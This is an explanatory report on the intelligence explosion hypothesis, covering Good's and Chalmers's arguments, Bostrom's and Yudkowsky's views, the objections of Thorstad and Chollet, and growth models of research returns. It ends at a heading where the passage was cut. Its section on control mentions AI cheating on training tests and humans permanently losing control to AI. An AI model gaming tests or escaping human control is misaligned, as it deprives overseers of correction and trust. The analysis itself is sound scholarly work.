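# The intelligence explosion and existential risk on the scale of the light cone

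## The two claims and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that would compress years of advances into months or less. Designing AI is intellectual work, so an AI that is good enough at such work could help design a better one, which would be even more useful for designing the next. If each round came faster than the last, AI systems could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before governments, or even the companies building them, had much time to react.

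The second claim is that humans who lost control of such an AI might never regain it, and that the consequences could extend beyond the Earth. Over billions of years, an AI, or people using one, could spread to distant galaxies, so a failure in a single century could determine what happens across a very large region of the universe. Physicists call everything that an event can influence its future light cone, and writers on existential risk have borrowed the phrase to describe stakes of this size.

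Joined together, the two claims make an argument in six steps:

1. AI can do AI research, or soon will.
2. The loop accelerates: each improvement brings the next one sooner, even though improvements may also get harder to find.
3. The acceleration carries AI far past human ability within a short time.
4. Humans could then permanently lose control, either to the AI or to whoever commands it.
5. The effects could spread through every part of the universe that anything leaving the Earth can still reach.
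6. With so much at stake, even a modest probability of this outcome deserves great weight in decisions made now.

Steps 1 to 5 describe what could happen, and step 6 is a rule for acting on it, which no experiment could confirm. The probability that all five factual steps are true is the product of each step's probability given the ones before it. If each of these were 80 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 33 per cent. That would still not be the probability of an AI catastrophe, because some steps could be true without the others and a catastrophe could happen in other ways.

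Someone can expect AI to cause a catastrophe without expecting an intelligence explosion, because AI that improved at an even pace for thirty years could still end up more powerful than the people supervising it. It is also possible to expect an explosion but not a catastrophe. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) regard loss of control as a serious danger, but note that AI could also speed up safety research, and that slow experiments, supply chains and regulation might limit what even a superhuman system achieves in the world. Accepting both claims doesn't commit anyone to measuring the loss on a cosmic scale, since a person who thinks it terrible for eight billion people to die may give no weight to galaxies that nobody has settled.

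### How people make and improve an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. A training program sets the parameters automatically. It gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, by having it attempt them and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Running the finished model is called inference.

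A model's quality depends on compute (the amount of calculation the developer can pay for), data, and algorithms, meaning the model's design and training methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures progress in algorithms by the compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It estimates that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Together these multiply to 11.25, which the study rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". By this measure, tripling the efficiency of its methods benefits a laboratory about as much as tripling its stock of chips. According to the study, most of the efficiency gain has come from many small changes that add up, with few breakthroughs among them.

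Finding those changes takes experiments. A researcher might train one small model with a proposed change and another without it, compare the two, and test the change again on larger models if it looks promising, since some gains disappear at scale. The computing power spent on testing research ideas is called experimental compute, as distinct from the compute used to train or run the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models these uses separately because a shortage of compute for any one of them could hold up progress.

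*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, 2026) divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. "AI doing AI research" can mean help with any part of this work. In a modest example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In the most ambitious version, an AI would decide which problems get the laboratory's compute, run the experiments, judge the results and train its own successor.

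Chan and colleagues describe the loop as having two halves. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the enlarged workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it further. Copying matters because training a human produces only one researcher, whereas a laboratory that has trained one capable artificial researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. The loop's generation time is how long one turn takes. Software improvements can go back into the research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Much recent writing therefore concentrates on a *software intelligence explosion*, which is driven by better algorithms, data and methods while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed.

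### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

The term "recursive self-improvement" has several definitions, which has caused confusion. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes some thirty texts, including one from 2007 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the term to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not limit the term to a single program that rewrites its own code. A loose arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres also qualifies, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. A system must help to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a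 whole sequence of systems.

Usage outside the research papers varies at least as much. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report that some commentators apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI development, some only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to full autonomy. Anthropic uses it in the last sense, only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Clark, writing separately, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of this kind from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories compounds. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) uses the term for models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and complain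 that the related terms "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

Suppose that a laboratory's staff, working with AI assistants, halve the time they need to produce each new model. Under the loosest definition, this is recursive self-improvement, which arguably began long ago. Under Anthropic's definition it is not, because people still choose what to build. Full autonomy would not guarantee acceleration either, because a fully automated laboratory could run short of good ideas faster than its AI researchers improved. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term in their technical work. This report uses it broadly to mean that AI contributes to making better AI, which then contributes more. Autonomy and acceleration are further claims that need separate support.

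Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Once AI does all of the software research, whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1 and nothing else gets in the way, but it fades if *r* is below 1.

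"Intelligence explosion" also has several meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, uses it for a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong defines it as a machine getting fast and consistent returns, over an extended period, from work on its own cognitive powers. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase only when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it when years of advances happen in months or less. A burst of ten years' progress in six months that then stopped would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but not Cunningham and colleagues'. It would meet Chalmers's definition only if it ended in superintelligence.

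This report uses the definition from Chan and colleagues because it describes something people could observe and sets no end point. *Singular growth* is growth that would pass every finite level before a fixed date. For example, a quantity that doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, and so on, would double infinitely many times within two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. No physical process could follow such a curve to the end, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend it into an S-shape long before then. Accelerating growth need not be singular, because growth rates can rise without limit and still be finite at every date. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish this case from infinite output in finite time.

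The older word "singularity" is best used only in quotations because it has had several meanings: a mathematical infinity, a point beyond which prediction fails and, for the economist William Nordhaus, economic growth above 20 per cent a year.

### How fast and how far

*Take-off* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, called fast or slow according to how long it takes. Cunningham records a test the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, under which take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow take-off by this test would require growth of about 19 per cent a year over those four years, far above any rate the world economy has reached.

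*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single task with the technology of 2010. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one from a mind that is qualitatively different. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gives the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might never arrive at a human insight.

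### Control, catastrophe and the light cone

*Misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The term does not imply malice. For example, a model rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to cheat on them, which is already an unintended goal. Permanent loss of control does not require misalignment. A fully obedient AI could give one government or company a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate all others. Chan and colleagues observe that checks on power within and between states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest.

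An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half of humanity would not qualify if civilisation later recovered. A tyranny that could never fall might well qualify, even if everybody survived under it. Vinge doubted that extinction was the most frightening possibility, and imagined human-like minds kept as components for narrow tasks.

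The *future light cone* contains all the places and times that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach. It is called a cone because light spreading from a single event traces out a cone on a diagram with space drawn across the page and time drawn upwards. The cosmology paper *Dark Energy and the Observable Universe* defines it by the time at which an observer elsewhere receives a signal that we emit now. Nothing travels faster than light, so nothing anyone does today can affect anything outside the cone. The related term *affectable universe* refers only to space, and means the part that something leaving the Earth today at nearly the speed of light could reach, given that the universe is expanding.

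### From Good to the AI laboratories

Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good added the mechanism. His *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) described an "explosion" that might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the idea its lasting form. Vinge's 1993 essay applied the word "singularity" to it and emphasised the danger. Yudkowsky popularised "recursive self-improvement" in writings of 2001 and 2008, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treated the explosion as a source of catastrophe that research should try to avert. Chalmers' *The Singularity*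 (2010) presented the argument to philosophers as premises and a conclusion, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience. AI companies later adopted the vocabulary. OpenAI published a post on the dangers of recursive self-improvement in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed with their own studies in 2026, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft co-wrote a paper with Chan and other colleagues that year.

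## The original arguments and the philosophers' objections

Good's argument takes up only a few sentences of his 1965 paper. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

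Three years earlier, in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) had described the procedure more concretely. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of an infant Newton, educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

Part of the inference is sound. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. The best machine it can design will be better than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. Chalmers spells out the reasoning this way and repeats it for each later machine.

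Good's argument implies nothing about the size of the improvements or the time between them, so it is compatible with histories in which no explosion occurs. The first new machine might be 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next 5 per cent more intelligent than the first, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would improve on the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer. Alternatively, every improvement might be as large as the one before but take twice as long to find. If the first took a year, only six would arrive within a century.

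Chalmers formulates a parody that shows the same gap, after a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion remarked that what is true of designing artificial systems may also be true of teaching people. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

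### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which step failed. In his notation, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
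2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a more cautious timeline than Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Every premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue. He thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

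He gives two arguments that AI is possible. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. In his later reply to critics he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, because intelligence may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and only beings on a planet that had that luck could make the argument.

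The move from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain, since beyond some point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because someone who has trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

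Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which Chalmers supports by turning Good's inference into a mathematical induction. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some ratio, and every later system can create one that exceeds itself by at least the same ratio, then enough generations will reach any level of intelligence. With a ratio of 1.1, and AI++ defined as a hundredfold increase, 49 generations would be enough. The induction depends on an assumption that Good left out, the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers points out that the thesis need not hold forever, because a hundred or so steps would be enough.

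The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains can converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step must be at least as big as the first. That is correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will continue. Chalmers more or less agreed, calling proportionality the key issue and regretting that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had concentrated on it.

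He also acknowledges a problem with units. If the thesis holds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm of the first. He answers that the scale must fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well. But we can hardly tell by intuition whether one mind is twice as intelligent as another or only a little more so, and the argument depends on that difference.

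Faster hardware offers a separate route, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion and traces to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AIs do the designing. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so speed would approach infinity in a finite time. A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa. Chalmers accepts that physics would eventually stop this growth, but sees no reason to think human brains are near the limit. Even if they were close to the best possible design, he argues, a system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would still be far beyond us.

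### Bostrom on speed and Yudkowsky on returns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the question of speed into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose that a project applies 100 units of effort a year and that each unit of intelligence takes 50. Intelligence then rises by 2 units a year. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise that to 4. But if effort doubles to 200 while recalcitrance quadruples to 200, intelligence rises by only 1 unit a year.

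The formula is true by definition, so what it predicts depends on how effort and recalcitrance change. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply after a crossover point at which the AI itself supplies most of it. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a take-off lasting from minutes to months or a few years was likely.

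One of his models illustrates how fast intelligence might grow. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures are easy to reproduce. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, starting at 1. People keep supplying one unit of effort, the system adds *I* units, and recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so each gain makes the next one easier. Intelligence then grows at the rate *kI*(1 + *I*), where *k* is set so that human effort alone would double *I* every 18 months.

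Now keep the starting point and the growth of effort the same, and change only the assumption about recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's assumption) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | 2,150 years |

The first doubling takes about twice as long in the slowest case as in the fastest, but a thousandfold gain takes more than a thousand times as long. Someone watching the start of the process could easily mistake one case for another.

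In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of self-improvement in a series of blog posts that fill most of their joint volume. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are high. These returns are how much more cognitive ability a system gets when it applies its existing ability to improving itself.

Much of Yudkowsky's case rests on human evolution. Within a few million years, natural selection enlarged our ancestors' brains from roughly the size of a chimpanzee's to three or four times that. Large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, so selection would have stopped enlarging them if the extra cognition had brought little benefit. Each step also didn't seem to need vastly more evolutionary time than the one before. Yudkowsky also treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of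 the number of transistors on a chip, as an underestimate of what AI could do, because human engineers kept up that pace with brains that never got faster. If the engineers had been running on their own chips, each generation of hardware would have sped up work on the next.

Both pieces of evidence have weaknesses. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than research ability, and people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without inventing writing, so accumulated culture must account for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The engineers behind Moore's law had the same brains throughout, but their numbers and budgets grew.

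### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that AI's intelligence will then accelerate for long enough to exceed ours by several orders of magnitude. Even exponential growth would have to continue for a long time to produce such an increase. A quantity growing at 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty.

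Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. Sustained growth of this kind is rare, so the claim starts out improbable and needs strong evidence. A current trend is not enough. Population once grew so fast that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026, yet in 2026 there are about eight billion people and growth is slowing. Defenders of an explosion can answer that acceleration also has a long history. David Roodman's 2020 model of world output, for example, fits about twelve thousand years of data with a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, though the economy has fallen behind that curve in recent decades. Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair in any case, but more extreme versions of the claim need more evidence than moderate ones.

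His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, so that the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because spending on people and equipment made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining ideas are hard to find no matter who looks for them.

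The third objection concerns bottlenecks. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, improving the rest can make it at most ten times faster. Research that depends on mining, factories and power stations has many such steps. Thorstad suspects that algorithms may have some too, because computer scientists have worked on search and neural networks for decades and may already be close to the best possible performance. The suggestion that performance is near its limit looks weak, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

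The fourth reason is physical. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions. This is a serious objection to a speed explosion, but a weaker one to a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses roughly the existing hardware.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Similarly, the transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

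The transistor comparison is persuasive, but the evidence from games is less so because it depends on the choice of units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises in a straight line multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so the odds grow exponentially. Whether that counts as linear or exponential progress in "intelligence" is a matter of convention. This doesn't vindicate Chalmers, though, since the proportionality thesis also depends on the choice of units.

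### What is left of the case for proportionality

Chalmers gives only brief positive evidence for proportionality. He says that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad calls this the observational argument and finds two faults in it. First, it relies on a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made. The same difference in ability may achieve less later. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. If we consider only design ability, there is no obvious reason to call the difference between Turing and an average person small, and the machines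 he designed had no design ability at all. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis unsupported, though not refuted.

Thorstad then considers Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first working simulation of a brain. An AI might read the whole Library of Congress, or run on more and faster hardware. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but limited, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only so much progress with it. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion similarly argued that unused hardware and unread text offer only one-time gains, which AI developers had probably already used up. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI might pass a threshold of general reasoning beyond which it improves itself rapidly. Thorstad accepts that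 these are possible but thinks they merely restate the hypothesis.

The remaining assumption, on which the 18-month model depends, is that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom infers this from history. If constant effort has doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each unit of capacity must have taken less effort to add than the one before. But effort rose enormously, as the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity implies, and capacity is not the same as intelligence. Thorstad's criticism is decisive on this point, because the historical record supports rising recalcitrance. Progress need not slow down, however, since effort could rise as well.

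### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that intelligence can be increased in isolation. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and it is specialised for the problems they present. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not do very well. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire ordinary human abilities. Most of what an educated person can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions that other people made. On this view, a better brain's surroundings soon limit what it can do. Chollet argued that civilisation as a whole improves itself, rather than any individual brain, and that it has done so for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion.

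Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed embodiment and culture. If intelligence needs a body and a society, developers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate both. This would take more resources, but the argument would still hold.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can write programs that program better still. Gains in that ability must also improve other abilities. An explosion in programming would then produce an explosion in whatever depends on programming, and perhaps in nothing else. Chalmers uses the term "correlation obstacles" for cases where other abilities fail to improve. They matter for the later steps of the combined argument, because a system could become a superhuman programmer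 and remain mediocre at politics or war.

So Chollet's objection is weakest where AI research is mostly code, tests and computation, all of which the AI can help to improve. It is stronger for abilities that take long contact with the physical or social world to acquire. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which Thorstad mentions as one possible way to quantify it.

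### When research gets harder but also faster

Suppose that a laboratory's AI systems do all its research, that doubling the quality of the software also doubles how much research they do in a day, and that each doubling takes 50 per cent more research than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of a year, the third takes about 0.56, and the total never passes four years, however many doublings follow. Progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find at every step. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, the second would take a year and a half and the third two and a quarter. The dividing line between acceleration and slowdown in this example is a doubling that takes exactly twice as much research as the previous one.

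Thorstad's fishing argument therefore cannot settle by itself whether an explosion will happen. As he acknowledges, many models that predict one already include diminishing research productivity. A small decline does become very large when compounded over many cycles, as he says, but growth in research output also compounds.

Growth may not compound as fast as the example assumes. *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 reply to the sceptics that Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought co-wrote, assumes by default that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that running two copies of a model is not like hiring two people, who would bring different training and ideas. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and specialise,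 whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few Avas would be worth having, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots. How much this matters probably depends on the work. A thousand identical programmers can test a thousand separate changes at once, but they may all overlook the same promising direction.

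Defenders have also made concessions. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which examines how much survives the philosophers' criticism, reaches a similar view. It judges the most extreme take-offs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI models enough to matter for safety.

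Thorstad's own reasoning allows for this. He says that diminishing research productivity may not greatly threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate, two or three years of algorithmic progress would be a nine- to twenty-sevenfold improvement, or between three and five doublings. Fitting those doublings into a few months would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, and it would not require proportionality to hold over dozens of generations. It would not necessarily produce superintelligence, which would take many more doublings, and Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth become harder to dismiss with each one.

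Neither side can say from general principles how many doublings there would be before rising difficulty overtook rising output. That depends on how large the returns are, which has to be measured. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that the historical record could rule out some of the curves.

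## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better

Economists already had an equation for measuring such returns. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth, and several recent studies of self-improving AI have adapted it. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour used to improve it, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which quality rises, and ^ marks a power. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. More research labour raises this rate, but higher quality lowers it because the easiest improvements have already been made.

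The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that λ is usually assumed to be at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

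The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same staff can improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, their rate of improvement halves each time the software's quality doubles, and if β is 3, it falls to an eighth.

To keep growth steady, a field has to add researchers fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so *E*^λ must grow in step with *A*^β. Quality then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. It also equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort, so those two rates give a rough estimate of *r* even when λ and β are unknown.

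### How much harder ideas have become

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho re-examined its US data in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year while research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent. Bloom and his co-authors assumed λ was 1 and put β at about 3.1, so *r* was about 0.32. If AI research had the same returns, each doubling of software quality would take more than eight times as much research as the one before, and no plausible growth in the number of AI researchers would keep up.

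That figure depends on the assumption that research drove the growth. Both series rose so smoothly together that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect on productivity. Bloom and his co-authors also measured research indirectly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men.

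Returns also differ greatly between fields. Even the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites for computer chips is compatible with a very high *r*. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, so *r* was roughly 5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give similar figures in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that both may be too high.

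### What changes when AI does the research

While people do the research, *E* depends on how many of them a laboratory can hire. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on *A*. Suppose a software improvement halves the compute needed to run one AI researcher. The laboratory can now run twice as many on the same chips, so research labour is proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives:

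d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ. The proportional growth rate is now *c* × *A*^(λ − β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r* is above 1. It falls if λ is smaller.

The earlier example of a fully automated laboratory fits this model with λ set to 1. In that example, *r* is 1.71 in the accelerating case and 0.63 in the slowing case.

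When *r* is below 1, progress slows but continues, and it can still be fast at first. Forethought gives an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same improvement would take about three years. Automation could therefore compress years of advances into months even if each doubling took longer than the last, provided the first doublings were fast enough.

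### A worked example

In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress might accelerate with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume that the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The second would then take 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

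After roughly 17 months, quality has doubled about 8.5 times and progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start. A year's worth of progress at the original speed would then take about five weeks. If nothing intervened, growth in the equation would become infinite 19 months from the start. Chan and colleagues do not expect this, because *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

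The total time is proportional to the length of the first doubling. The 4.5 months used for that doubling is based on recent progress, with no sudden jump in speed when the AI workforce takes over. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, as in Forethought's example, the total would fall from 17 months to less than four.

The result also depends on more than *r*. Halving both exponents leaves their ratio unchanged but halves their difference, from 0.39 to 0.195. Each doubling then takes 87 per cent as long as the last instead of 76 per cent, and progress takes about 32 months to become ten times faster. The table includes an intermediate case, with λ at the usual maximum of 1.

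| λ | β | *r* | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 32 months | 130,000-fold |

The ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. The amount software must improve before progress becomes ten times faster, shown in the last column, may matter more than the delay. With the lowest exponents, software would have to improve 130,000-fold, so it would be much more likely to reach a ceiling first.

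In this report, *r* always means the ratio, but Ord uses the letter for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1 for acceleration. In Chan and colleagues' example, both equal 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. Halving the exponents lowers Ord's *r* to 1.195 and leaves the ratio at 1.39.

### How researchers estimated the returns

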